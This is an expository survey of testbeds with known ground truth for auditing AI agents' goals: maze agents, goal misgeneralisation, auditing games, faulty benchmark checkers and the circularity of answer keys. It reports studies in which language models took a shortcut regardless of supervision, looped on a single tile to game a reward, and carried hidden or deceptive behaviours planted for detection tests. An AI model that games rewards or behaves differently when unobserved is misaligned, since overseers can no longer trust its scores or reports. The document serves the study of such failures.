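# Simulators and games with known ground truth as tests of goal auditing

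## What a testbed with known ground truth is, and which truths it holds

Goal auditing is the practice of investigating an AI system to determine what it is pursuing. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that nobody has yet established a reliable way to attribute goals to AI agents. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a given auditor or tool is any good. One way round this is to practise on systems whose goal somebody already knows. A testbed with known ground truth is a collection of such systems, together with the world they act in and an answer key that the auditor doesn't see. Simulators and games seem a natural place to build one because the program that generates a world also keeps a complete record of it, although that record may not include the goal.

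### A mouse in a maze

A program draws a maze at random and puts a mouse, a piece of cheese and a red gem in it. At each step, a neural network receives a picture of the maze and outputs the mouse's next move. An auditor has to determine whether the mouse's goal is the cheese or the gem.

Researchers have built this maze and studied networks that navigate it. The maze is a modified level of Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games in which a program generates new levels each time. The mouse-steering network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) has 3.5 million parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A modern language model has far more, but 3.5 million is still far too many for anyone to work out what the mouse is trying to do by reading them.

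The network is an agent, meaning a system that observes and acts. The maze, with its walls, objects and rules of movement, is its environment. The latent state is the full set of facts about that environment at a given moment, including the positions of every wall, the mouse, the cheese and the gem, and anything else the program tracks. It is called "latent" because the agent or the auditor may not see all of it. In this maze the picture shows everything, but in a card game, or in a maze that the mouse saw only from floor level, much of the state would be hidden.

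The network learned to run mazes by reinforcement learning. It played many levels, code gave it a numerical score (the training reward), and an algorithm adjusted its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The builder of a cheese-seeking mouse might award ten points for touching the cheese and nothing for anything else. The network's learned goal is whatever it pursues in new mazes after training.

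The auditor's level of access makes a large difference. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) classifies access using terms from security and software testing. Black-box access lets a person choose inputs and study the outputs, which here means setting up mazes and watching where the mouse goes. White-box access also lets them retrain the network and inspect its weights and activations (the numbers it computes on the way from a given picture to a given move). Grey-box access is anything in between. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how developers made and deployed the system. This kind needs the most care in a test of auditors, because an auditor who has read the reward code and seen the training mazes already has much of the answer.

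White-box auditors rely heavily on probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a fact about the world from a network's activations. In *High-level interpretability*, a 2023 write-up of experiments in the cheese maze, Paul Colognese used a kind of probe that takes the activations at a single position in the image and predicts whether the mouse is there. Probes need labelled examples, which a simulator can supply automatically because it already stores the mouse's position.

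A successful probe shows that a network contains the information, but the network may not use it. To test for use, researchers intervene on the activations or the weights and check whether the behaviour changes as they predicted. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* reports finding activations that track the cheese's position, and changing where the mouse went by adding vectors (lists of numbers) to the activations.

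### State, reward and goal

The simulator holds the exact latent state. Arghal and colleagues, whose grid worlds are simpler than Procgen's, define each world as a function that labels every cell of an n-by-n grid as wall, open or goal. Every move has a fixed outcome, so a standard search algorithm can find the best route from any cell, and researchers can then mark each of the agent's moves as optimal or not. They can also use the recorded state to check a probe's prediction of an object's position. Arghal and colleagues chose grids that the agent sees in full, partly because an agent that has to remember and explore can fail for reasons unrelated to its goal. But the state doesn't include the mouse's goal. If a cheese-seeking network and a gem-seeking one start at the same point in the same maze, their recorded starting states are identical.

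The builder also knows the training reward exactly, because it is a few lines of code. It is a function R that takes a state, an action and the next state, and returns the number used to score the mouse in training. The reward is good evidence about what the mouse pursues, since training keeps whatever scores well, but several different goals can score equally well.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the standard terms for this point in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the criterion used in training the base objective. If the trained network searches for outputs that score well on some criterion of its own, they call that criterion the mesa-objective. No programmer specifies the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion the training process found that performed well. In their toy example, an agent earns 1 for reaching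 a door, and every door in the training mazes is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same score on every training maze. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent might head for either a door or a red object.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran such experiments on real networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a mouse on random mazes in which the cheese was always in the upper right corner, then tested it with the cheese in other places. The mouse still navigated the mazes competently, but it went to the corner and ignored the cheese. In a second version, they rewarded it for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward had no bug in either case, but training never separated the cheese from the corner, or the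 colour from the shape.

No document or log file records the learned goal. If it is anywhere, it is in the weights, in a form that nobody can yet read directly. The network may not even have a goal in the usual sense. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without pursuing anything, and a network could likewise be a collection of useful reflexes. They therefore distinguish the mesa-objective, which the network's own search uses, from the behavioural objective, which its behaviour appears to optimise.

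Langosco and colleagues turn the behavioural version into a calculation. Write τ for a trajectory, the sequence of states and moves in one run. Start with a prior η(R) over the rewards the mouse might be pursuing, and work out how probable the trajectory would be under each. Bayes' rule then gives

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) · η(R).

They count a policy as goal-directed only if hypotheses of this kind predict its runs better, on average, than the hypothesis that it is an unoptimised device following some fixed rule. Under the formula, the odds of cheese against gem after watching a run equal the odds beforehand multiplied by p(τ | cheese) / p(τ | gem). When both objects lie down the same corridor, that ratio stays close to 1 for the whole approach, and the auditor learns almost nothing. When the corridor forks, with cheese to the left and gem to the right, a single turn can change the odds a lot.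 A level in which two candidate goals call for different actions is called a distinguishing level.

An exact record of the state and an exact copy of the reward help identify an agent's learned goal, but they don't establish it. The reward suggests the leading candidate, and control over the state lets the builder design mazes where the candidate goals lead to different behavior. However, the agent may have learned a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. Langosco's first mouse was rewarded for reaching the cheese but learned to go to the top right corner. If the builder had recorded "cheese" as the correct answer, an auditor who answered "the top right corner" would have been wrongly marked down. So before anyone can score an audit, somebody has to check that the agent has the goal it was trained for, which is harder than it sounds.

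Sometimes a one-word answer key is too short to describe a network's goals. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* examines a network from Langosco's corner experiments and finds that it goes to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others. The paper concludes that the network pursues more than one goal. An accurate key would have to specify which goal prevails in which mazes.

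Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that there is an objective fact about a system's goal to put in an answer key. They also use the example of a mouse and cheese. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, whether it wants cheese or relief from hunger, and whether it would still come if it could only eat the cheese later. Each answer makes the goal more specific, and they see no general way to tell a mouse with the broader goal from one with the narrower goal. They also describe a maze with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a cheese-seeking strategy as any other. In their view, a measurement of goal-directedness only shows how well someone's formal model fits the system.

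This problem is serious for a general theory of goals but seems milder for a testbed. An auditor choosing between cheese and gem needs mazes where the two are in different places, but doesn't need to know whether the mouse would also accept cream cheese. However, the verdict holds only relative to the list of candidates someone drew up, and a builder thinking about cheese and gems would easily leave off the corner. Langosco and colleagues ran into this in CoinRun, a Procgen game where the agent should collect a coin that, in training, always sat by the wall at the right-hand end of the level. Their agent seemed to have learned "move right", but "move towards a tall wall" explained the same behaviour, and they needed further experiments to favour the first.

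### Where the idea came from

The auditing game is older than its use in mazes. Evan Hubinger's 2019 essay *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes it as an exercise of OpenAI's Clarity team, which Olah then led. One researcher alters an image classifier, for example so that it labels pictures containing both a dog and a cat as "rifle". A second researcher gets the altered network and has to work out what was changed using interpretability tools (methods for studying a network's insides), without looking at the cases it gets wrong. The other half of the testbed idea comes from *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, also from 2019, in which Hubinger proposed training an agent where several simple goals explain the reward equally well, then testing it where those goals lead to different behavior.

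Hubinger's fuller proposal for automating audits appeared in August 2021 and Colognese's games, written under Hubinger's mentorship, in November 2022, according to the dates on *AI Auditing*, a topic page of the forum LessWrong. The 2021 proposal concerned language models. A judge writes a specification of how the model should behave. An attacker modifies a model to violate the specification as badly as possible while trying to avoid detection. An auditor receives the modified model, including its internals, but neither the training data nor the original model, and describes what is wrong. The judge then scores the description and can give partial credit. For example, if the attacker trained the model on media from one political side and the auditor reports that it talks about politics too much, the auditor gets a medium-low score.

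Hubinger let the auditor run the model freely, arguing that the usefulness of interpretability tools should be demonstrated rather than built into the rules. In the more ambitious second stage, a language model would take over the auditor's job and write the description. Hubinger worried about deceptive models, which might behave well on every input a tester thinks to try.

Colognese carried the game over to questions about what goes on inside an agent, and to worlds small enough to control. A blue team claims to have a method that can detect or change some internal property. A red team builds a task to test the claim, and if the blue team passes, the red team builds a harder one. Colognese sketched four such games:

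- Detecting optimisers. The red team trains one network to play chess well and another to make random legal moves, and the blue team must show which one is optimising. A harder version adds networks that imitate a player looking only a move or two ahead.
- Detecting objectives. Several networks run mazes with various objects in them, each heading for a different object, and the blue team says which is heading for what. In the chess variant one of two players has learned to capture the queen instead of the king, which is tricky because the two aims so often call for the same moves.
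- Retargeting objectives. The blue team alters a maze-runner so that it heads for an object of the red team's choosing.
- Editing the world model, the network's internal picture of its surroundings. The blue team might change a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the red team then asks it the way there from London.

Here the judge checks that the blue team got its answer from the method being tested, which is a different job from the one Hubinger gave it. Colognese's rules let the blue team run the network on any input the red team hasn't forbidden, so the blue team can easily cheat, even by accident, by watching what the network does. A few moves are enough to tell a competent chess player from a random one without interpretability. In the maze, the blue team could release the mouse and note where it stops, which would give the correct answer without testing the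 method. Newer tests on language models try to rule this out through their design. *Pando* (2026) trains a known decision rule into each model and gives every auditor the same ten questions and answers. Some auditors also get the output of a white-box tool, so any gain over the shared transcript is due to the tool. *AuditBench* (2026) compares tools across 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour.

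Colognese tried the detection game on a small scale in the 2023 experiments, using three networks. Langosco's team had trained one to find cheese and another to reach the corner, and the third had random weights. Probes recovered the cheese's position better from the middle and later layers of the cheese-seeker than from the same layers of the other two, but they recovered the gem's position from the cheese-seeker only about as well as from the random network. These results correctly suggested that the first network's goal was the cheese. But a network that had learned to avoid cheese would also need to track it, and Colognese concedes that the method can't distinguish the two. The method also fails on the corner-seeker, because probes could find the top right corner in all three networks.

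## Choosing the simulator or game

The choice of simulator or game determines much of what an auditor can find out. The maze, for example, was probably part of the reason Colognese's probes failed on the corner-seeker. A corner is easy to see in the image, so finding it in a network's activations is weak evidence that the network is heading there.

### What to look for

The builder needs the whole latent state in a form that other code can read. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) is a two-dimensional survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters, and a single object holds the entire state. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) is a library of grid worlds whose state object includes the grid, the agent, the rules, the goal and the random number generator's key. Records like these supply labels for probes. *State Trace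 Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026) used them to describe the agent's situation at every step, including its position, its next subgoal and what it was carrying, without any human labelling. However, the label for whether the last move brought the agent "closer" came from the network's own estimate of future reward, so it isn't ground truth.

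A simulator or game should also allow the same situation to be rerun with one thing changed. In Procgen, a random seed fixes a level's layout, appearance and starting positions, according to *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023). Procgen's transitions are deterministic, as Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues explain in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), so the same seed and the same moves give the same run. However, moving the cheese without changing the walls requires editing the level directly. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues rebuilt the cheese maze as a simpler grid world, partly to make custom levels easier to build. They could then test one mouse on 122 levels with the same walls and starting point but the cheese in different places.

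It helps a great deal if code can compute the best possible play. Abdel Sadek's team used a graph algorithm to find the best score possible in each maze. They needed it to estimate regret, which is how far a policy π falls short of that best score in a level θ under a goal R:

G^R(π; θ) = max_π′ V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ).

Here V^R is the expected total reward under R, with later rewards counting for less, and the maximum is over all possible policies. The graph algorithm gives the first term exactly, and the team estimated the second by averaging the policy's reward over actual runs. A mouse with almost no regret for the corner and high regret for the cheese is good at reaching the corner, while one with high regret for both may just be bad at navigating.

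The same calculation helps to sort levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen margin. Because the definition requires only one such policy, an auditor may see a proxy-seeking agent do well on the true goal even in a distinguishing level. For example, if two equally short routes lead to the corner and only one passes the cheese, a corner-seeking mouse may pick up the cheese by luck.

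The simulator or game should generate many levels, because an agent trained on only a few may memorise them, leaving the auditor with no general goal to find. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did as well on new levels as on the training ones. Agents trained in the same work on one fixed sequence of levels looked competent on the first several, but testing them on a shuffled sequence showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

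One world should also support several goals, so that agents with different goals can face identical levels. Abdel Sadek's team built three such worlds. Two are mazes that pair cheese with a corner or a dish, and in the third a mouse collects keys to open chests. Collecting every key makes sense when there are 3 keys and 10 chests, but wastes time when there are 10 keys and 3 chests. The builder can also set the share of training levels in which the goals call for different actions. Under ordinary training, the corner maze produced mice with the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%, while 1% was enough to prevent it in the dish maze.

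Speed also matters because a test needs many agents. Cobbe's team reported about 24 GPU-hours for 200 million steps of one Procgen game, while a billion steps of Craftax take about an hour on a single GPU. This comparison is rough because the games and networks differ.

### The main families

*Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes MiniGrid, the simplest family here. Its worlds are grids of tiles that hold walls, keys, balls and boxes. The text instruction can change at every reset, and the builder can replace the reward function.

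| Family | Restart and replay | Best play | Possible goals | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | Easy; deterministic by default | Search | Many | Part of the grid or all of it |
| XLand-MiniGrid | Easy; one state object | Subgoals follow from the rules | Millions of sampled tasks | A small window; rules and goal usually hidden |
| Procgen mazes | By seed; editing takes more work | Search, given the layout | A few, set by the objects in the maze | Normally the whole maze, as a picture |
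| Sokoban | Easy | Solver, slow on hard puzzles | Few | The whole board |
| Craftax | Easy; one state object | No practical method | 65 rewarded achievements | The player's surroundings, as symbols or a picture |
| Othello and chess | Easy | Very strong engines | Few | The whole board |
| Secret-role text games | Roles and transcript are easy to restore; a model's replies may vary | No practical method | One or more per role | Its own role and the conversation |

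Othello and chess work well for testing whether a tool can recover the board state from a network's activations. They are less useful for testing goal auditors, because almost every trained player has the same goal, to win. Someone building a test can train a player to lose or to pursue the opponent's queen, but has to invent each of these goals.

In secret-role games such as Mafia, some players hide their allegiance and the others try to expose them. The program assigns the roles, so it has a record of who has reason to lie. But a role is only an assigned goal, and a language model told to play the saboteur may play it badly or drop it halfway. The list of roles therefore can't yet serve as ground truth for the goals the models actually pursue.

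### Seeing less and planning more

When the agent sees everything, the best action depends only on the current state, and an auditor can check whether any single move suits the cheese or the gem. When the agent sees only part of the world, the best action depends on everything it has observed and done so far, or equivalently on the belief b_t = P(s_t | h_t), the probability of each state s_t given the history h_t. Nasir and colleagues, whose agents see a 5-by-5 window of a 9-by-9 world, note that computing this belief exactly takes too much computation in practice. Hiding part of the world therefore makes the best action harder to compute. It also makes behaviour more ambiguous, because a mouse that walks away from the cheese may be after something else or may never have seen the cheese.

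Hiding information makes agents rely on memory and lets one player deceive another, so it is useful when the test is about memory or deception. For a first test of whether a tool can distinguish a cheese-seeking goal from a gem-seeking one, a full view is better.

Difficulty involves a similar trade-off. In an open grid, an agent can do well without planning by stepping towards its target. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so an agent that doesn't plan can make the puzzle unsolvable. XLand-MiniGrid goes further by building its tasks backwards. A program picks a goal, such as putting a red circle next to a green one, then adds rules for making the objects that the goal requires. In one task, the agent has to put a blue pyramid next to a purple square, which turns the pair into the red circle. Putting the purple square next to a yellow circle instead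 makes the task unsolvable. The program adds distractor rules like this to stop agents from succeeding by trying everything.

Craftax is richer still, with nine generated floors, 19 kinds of creature, and potions whose effects change every game. This makes the answer key hard to write. The reward gives 1 to 8 points for each of 65 achievements, plus small amounts for health gained or lost. In early trials every achievement was worth 1 point, and agents learned to avoid the dungeons because they usually died there. An auditor might say that such an agent's goal was to stay out of dungeons, and it isn't clear how to mark that answer.

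Agents also have to be competent enough in an environment for their behavior to show what goal they are pursuing. Both training methods that Nasir's team compared did very badly on the hardest XLand-MiniGrid tasks, where the agent must line up objects to make others. The medium-difficulty tasks in that library look like the best compromise for studying planning, since each has a single stated goal and a chain of steps that code can compute.

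### A visible reward and a hidden score

*Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017) introduced the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small worlds that each have a visible reward, which the agent learns from, and a hidden performance score, which measures what the designers actually wanted. In one world, a narrow corridor contains a tile that halts the agent half the time, and a longer route passes a button that disables the tile. The designers wanted the agent to risk being halted. They tested two learning algorithms: A2C learned to press the button, and Rainbow walked straight down the corridor. In another world, both algorithms pushed a box irretrievably into a corner when a slightly longer solution would have avoided it.

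In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned these worlds into text and gave them to four language models from 2025. The prompt contained the grid, the agent's identity and the available moves, but no goal and no description of the reward. In the Absent Supervisor world, a shortcut lowers the reward only when a supervisor is present. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden score.

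The Boat Race world rewards the agent for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the designers want it to complete laps. In one run, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single tile, even though it wrote in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged 48.42 on the hidden score, against 12.66 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's visible reward was 9.43, lower than its hidden score, so the gap between the two didn't expose the loop here, and the researchers found it by reading the runs.

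A model may not know its task if it hasn't been told. To test this, Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, and its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. They stress that this is still far below the Thinking model's score without the instruction. But the instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models, so not knowing the task seems to explain much of the Instruct model's failure.

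A good hidden score can also mislead. In the off-switch world, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27, near the maximum, but it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect when it walked into it. After being shut down, it concluded that the object "must have been picked up", so its score isn't evidence that it was willing to be interrupted.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Before training, these models did badly on both scores. Afterwards, the two largest earned about 22 in Boat Race by going back and forth, and their hidden score was near 0. Laps would have earned about 50. On an island where the agent must reach a goal without falling in the water, most of the smaller models learned to head for the water. Reaching either the water or the goal ends the episode, and ending it early avoids the penalty for each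 extra step. An auditor might say that such a model is trying to reach water, finish quickly, or reach a goal it has misidentified. The visible and hidden scores are identical in this world, so they can't show which explanation is right.

### When the simulator is wrong

So far the simulator's verdicts have counted as correct, but two audits from 2026 found many that were wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 142 tasks in three robot-manipulation benchmarks, where a hand-written success checker uses the simulated state to determine whether the robot followed its instruction. A language model read each instruction and the checker's code, then proposed situations in which the checker's verdict would contradict the instruction. The model built those situations in the unmodified simulator and ran the checker. A second model, without access to the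 code, judged the outcome from pictures.

Of 568 proposed situations, 183 produced the predicted verdict, and after review 61 distinct defects remained across 49 tasks. Forty were phantom successes, where the checker passed a task that the robot hadn't done, and 21 were silent failures, where it rejected a task done properly. Two human annotators confirmed all 61. In one case the checker passed a robot that was still holding a computer mouse 21 centimetres above its stand. The simulator had the right positions and forces, but the checker counted the mouse as released because the last command sent to the gripper was "open".

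Song and colleagues then repaired the checkers and rescored existing robot policies. On RoboTwin 2.0, where they ran all 50 tasks, between 3.1% and 5.6% of each policy's verdicts changed. The largest change for any policy was 9.1%, on RoboDojo, but there they ran only the 11 tasks with known defects. The policy rankings stayed the same. Results on individual tasks changed much more, and one policy's success rate at pressing a bell fell from 95% to 20%.

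In the second audit, *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) checked 34 simulated tools in four benchmarks for software agents. They turned each tool's description into testable conditions, called most of the tools, and compared the state before and after. They confirmed seven tool defects and one flaw in a grader. They chose some of the benchmarks because they already knew of defects, so these counts don't give an error rate. In one benchmark, AgentDojo, they checked all 25 tools that change the state, and at least 5 didn't match their descriptions.

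The worst case is MedAgentBench, a simulated medical records system. When an agent writes to a patient's record, it receives a message that the request was "executed successfully", but the record doesn't change. The benchmark's paper discloses this simplification, but the agent never learns of it. The grader relies on the message as evidence of the write. An auditor who looked only at the records would find no updates and might wrongly conclude that the agent didn't want to make any.

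A tool that passes such an audit may still have faults. When Bellibatlu and colleagues planted 51 faults in real tools, their checker caught 11. Ordinary test runs may not reveal a fault either. One telecom tool adds data to suspended phone lines, although its description requires an active line. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers this fault, so the researchers built 1,120 runs that trigger it. The benchmark's grader passed all of them, then failed all of them once the tool was repaired.

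### What to check before training any agents

- Solve every test level under each candidate goal. Cobbe's team believe that over 99% of Procgen levels are solvable but don't guarantee it, and some of Abdel Sadek's evaluation levels were unsolvable. An agent that fails one of those has revealed nothing about its goal.
- Check each level's label. Moving the cheese out of the corner usually makes a level distinguishing, but not if every shortest route to the corner still passes the cheese.
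- Save a state, play the same moves from it twice, and compare the results.
- Try the success checker on half-finished tasks and on unusual but valid solutions. Song's team also required success to last for one second, because one checker had passed a stack of blocks that was already toppling. They reran the repaired checkers on 1,233 expert demonstrations to make sure that they hadn't become too strict.
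- Compare the state before and after each kind of action with the message that the agent receives. Grade from the state, and tell the agent about any simplification that affects what its actions do.
- Watch some complete runs. The scores alone wouldn't have revealed that Qwen had mistaken an off-switch for something to collect.

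## Training agents whose goal is known, and checking that they have it

Once the test environment works, the builder needs agents to put in it and a record of each agent's goal. There are four main ways to make an agent with a known goal: reward the goal, supply it as an input, copy an agent that already has it, or build it into the network by hand. These methods differ in what they tell the builder about the resulting agent.

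### Ways to make the agent

The usual way to give an agent a known goal is to choose a reward and train on it. When training succeeds, the builder knows little more than that the agent scores well on levels like the training ones. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general result that if the training environment is ambiguous between goals, the trained agent may keep its abilities in a new environment but pursue a different goal there. The result does not establish how often this happens.

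A builder can also supply the goal as an input, for example by adding the instruction "go to the gem" to each level. The same network, with the same weights, can then be a cheese-seeker or a gem-seeker, which allows a clean comparison. However, the auditor must not see the instruction, and finding it in the activations with a probe doesn't show that the agent follows it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes two ways an agent that works towards targets can fail: it may be bad at reaching its target, or the target may be wrong. Some planning agents propose their own targets along the way, so the target an agent is pursuing at a given moment may not be one the builder chose.

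To train an agent by imitation, the builder needs a teacher with a known goal. In a maze, the teacher can be a few lines of code that find the shortest path to the cheese. The builder records that program's moves in thousands of mazes and trains a network to copy them. The network only has to match the teacher in those mazes, so it may not have learned the teacher's goal. If the cheese was always in the corner, the network's goal is as ambiguous as that of a mouse trained on reward.

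Language model researchers use a version of this method. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) prompted a model to behave in some hidden way, recorded its answers, had another model lightly edit them, and then trained the first model to give the edited answers without the prompt.

A copy may also differ internally from other agents. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) used seven techniques to train 61 small language models with odd or unwanted behaviours, then made 96 more by distillation, which trains one network to imitate another's outputs. Interpretability tools often did worse on the distilled models than on models made by standard fine-tuning. Large differences between models remained after the researchers allowed for how strongly each one showed its behaviour. A tool's score therefore depends partly on how the agents were made, and a test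 that uses only one training method may reflect that method more than the quality of the tool.

The most certain method is to build the network by hand. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models, so the builder knows the mechanism as well as the behaviour. In a 2023 talk, *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher at the safety organisation FAR AI, described trying something similar for goals by embedding rewards in toy models and testing whether probes could find the rewards. He said it was "very easy" to find how these models planned, "but I think those are unrealistic now".

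A tool could pass tests on such models because someone had organized their internals neatly, then fail on a network whose internals training had left disorganized. Garriga-Alonso later turned to a network trained to play Sokoban, which is more realistic, but nobody had written its goals and plans into it.

The 85 main networks in *InterpBench* (2024) are transformers trained so that designated parts carry out a known program. They have more attention heads (units that move information between positions) than most of the compiled originals, and some of those heads play no role in the program, so a tool can be wrong about them. However, the programs only process short sequences and don't control an agent.

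According to *How to train your model organism* (2026), a realistic test model should reliably show the installed behaviour, stay about as capable as the model it came from, and have outputs and activations that don't reveal that it is a test model. Hand-built networks do well on the first requirement but badly on the last. For goal auditing in mazes, training on reward still looks like the best default, provided that somebody checks that the agent has learned the intended goal.

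### How the right reward produces the wrong goal

The check is necessary because of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new levels but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. The standard examples are the corner-seeking mouse and the coin-collecting agent that ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralisation requires training levels varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over, and a proxy goal that correlates with the reward during training but not afterwards. They expect agents to learn a proxy when it is simpler than the true goal or yields reward more often.

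Their keys-and-chests experiment shows that the proxy needn't match the reward perfectly. They rewarded an agent only for opening chests, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

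In a small grid world, Langosco's team used their agent-or-device comparison to distinguish policies with the wrong goal from policies that were simply lost. The comparison assigned a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that travelled efficiently to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to one that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The researchers say that this calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

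More variety in training helps, but the amount needed differs from game to game. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering the coin over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The maze required more variety. When Langosco's team let the cheese appear in increasingly large regions around the corner, the mouse kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

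### How rare can the distinguishing levels be?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied this question in their three generated grid worlds, where the proxy goals are a corner, a dish and collecting too many keys. They start from a simple calculation. Scale the rewards so that the total for any level lies between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training. A mouse that always pursues the proxy can still get the maximum on all the other levels, so

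V(best policy) − V(proxy-seeker) ≤ α,

where V is the average total reward in training. If one level in 1,000 is distinguishing, the proxy-seeker gives up at most a thousandth of a point per level. Training never reaches the exact maximum, so it may well stop with that tiny loss still in place.

Their remedy is to train against the worst case, using the minimax-regret objective. An adversary chooses the levels where the mouse's regret (its shortfall from the best possible score) is highest, and the mouse learns to keep that regret low. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels. The team proved that if the mouse sees the whole level, a policy within ε of optimal for this objective also scores within ε of the best possible on any later mix of levels.

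The experiments used mazes of 13 by 13 cells, each with walls placed at random in about a quarter of the cells. The team varied α from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with 0 and 1 as baselines, and always rewarded the true goal. They compared three ways of choosing training levels:

- Domain randomisation, the ordinary method, draws levels at random from a fixed mix.
- PLR⊥ keeps a store of levels where the mouse's regret is high and trains on those.
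- ACCEL does the same but also adds edited copies of stored levels, with a wall or the mouse's starting point changed. In the main experiments, no edit moved the cheese or changed the number of keys.

PLR⊥ and ACCEL need the best possible score on each level. The team tried both computing it exactly with a graph algorithm and estimating it as the highest score the mouse had achieved on that level. They trained each mouse for 200 million steps, or 400 million in the keys world, then measured its average reward on 256 distinguishing levels.

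Domain randomisation needed a share of about 10% to avoid proxy-seekers in the keys world and the corner maze, compared with 1% in the dish world. At a share of 1% in the corner maze, every regret-based version produced mice that went to the cheese. ACCEL with exact best scores avoided proxy-seekers in all three worlds at every share above zero, even one in 100,000. PLR⊥ with estimated best scores was the weakest regret-based combination overall.

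The one bad failure was in the keys world, where ACCEL with estimated scores did worse than domain randomisation. High scores are hard to reach by chance when chests are scarce, so the mouse's best score so far was a poor estimate of the highest possible score, and the adversary chose the wrong levels.

To rule out incompetence, the team also scored the mice on the proxy goals, which it had never rewarded. Proxy scores were high where true scores were low, and in nearly all cases the mice still did well on levels where the goals agreed. But these scores are averages over several training runs, so they don't show how many mice learned each goal. An average halfway between success and failure could mean that half the mice seek cheese or that every mouse seeks it half the time, and someone writing an answer key needs to know which.

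The paper's additional experiments show how much the result depends on details a builder might overlook. In the dish world, the mouse's input contained six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. With a single copy of each, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares. Builders who want a proxy goal can therefore encourage it by repeating the proxy's position in the input.

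The goal a mouse learns also depends on how long it trains. With one distinguishing level in 1,000, domain randomisation gradually stopped producing dish-seekers after 200 million steps, so the goal listed for a mouse in the answer key may no longer be correct if someone trains it further.

A test of auditors needs mice with each kind of goal, and these experiments suggest how to train them. Domain randomisation with few or no distinguishing levels should produce proxy-seekers, and training entirely on distinguishing levels should produce cheese-seekers. But the training method alone doesn't establish a mouse's goal with enough certainty for an answer key. When the team moved the cheese around a single maze, some of the regret-trained mice did badly with the cheese in certain positions, although they did well with it elsewhere.

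### The circularity objection

Suppose the answer key lists cheese as a network's internal goal. To confirm this, somebody would have to look inside the network and recognise the goal. They would need a reliable tool for doing this, which is what we are running the test to find. Nobody can write the answer key without such a tool, and the test seems unnecessary once we have one.

Cooney and colleagues ran into this problem when testing lie detectors. A model that says something false is lying only if it believes otherwise, so they needed models whose beliefs had been verified. In seven existing families of trained test models, they found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They point out that verifying a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so such a test can only use models whose lies are detectable in at least some setting.

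Researchers built 13 models whose written reasoning stated the hidden belief, then tested four detectors on them. The three that used activations or answer probabilities scored between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. The fourth, which read the written reasoning, scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected the models by reading their reasoning, so the test favoured this detector.

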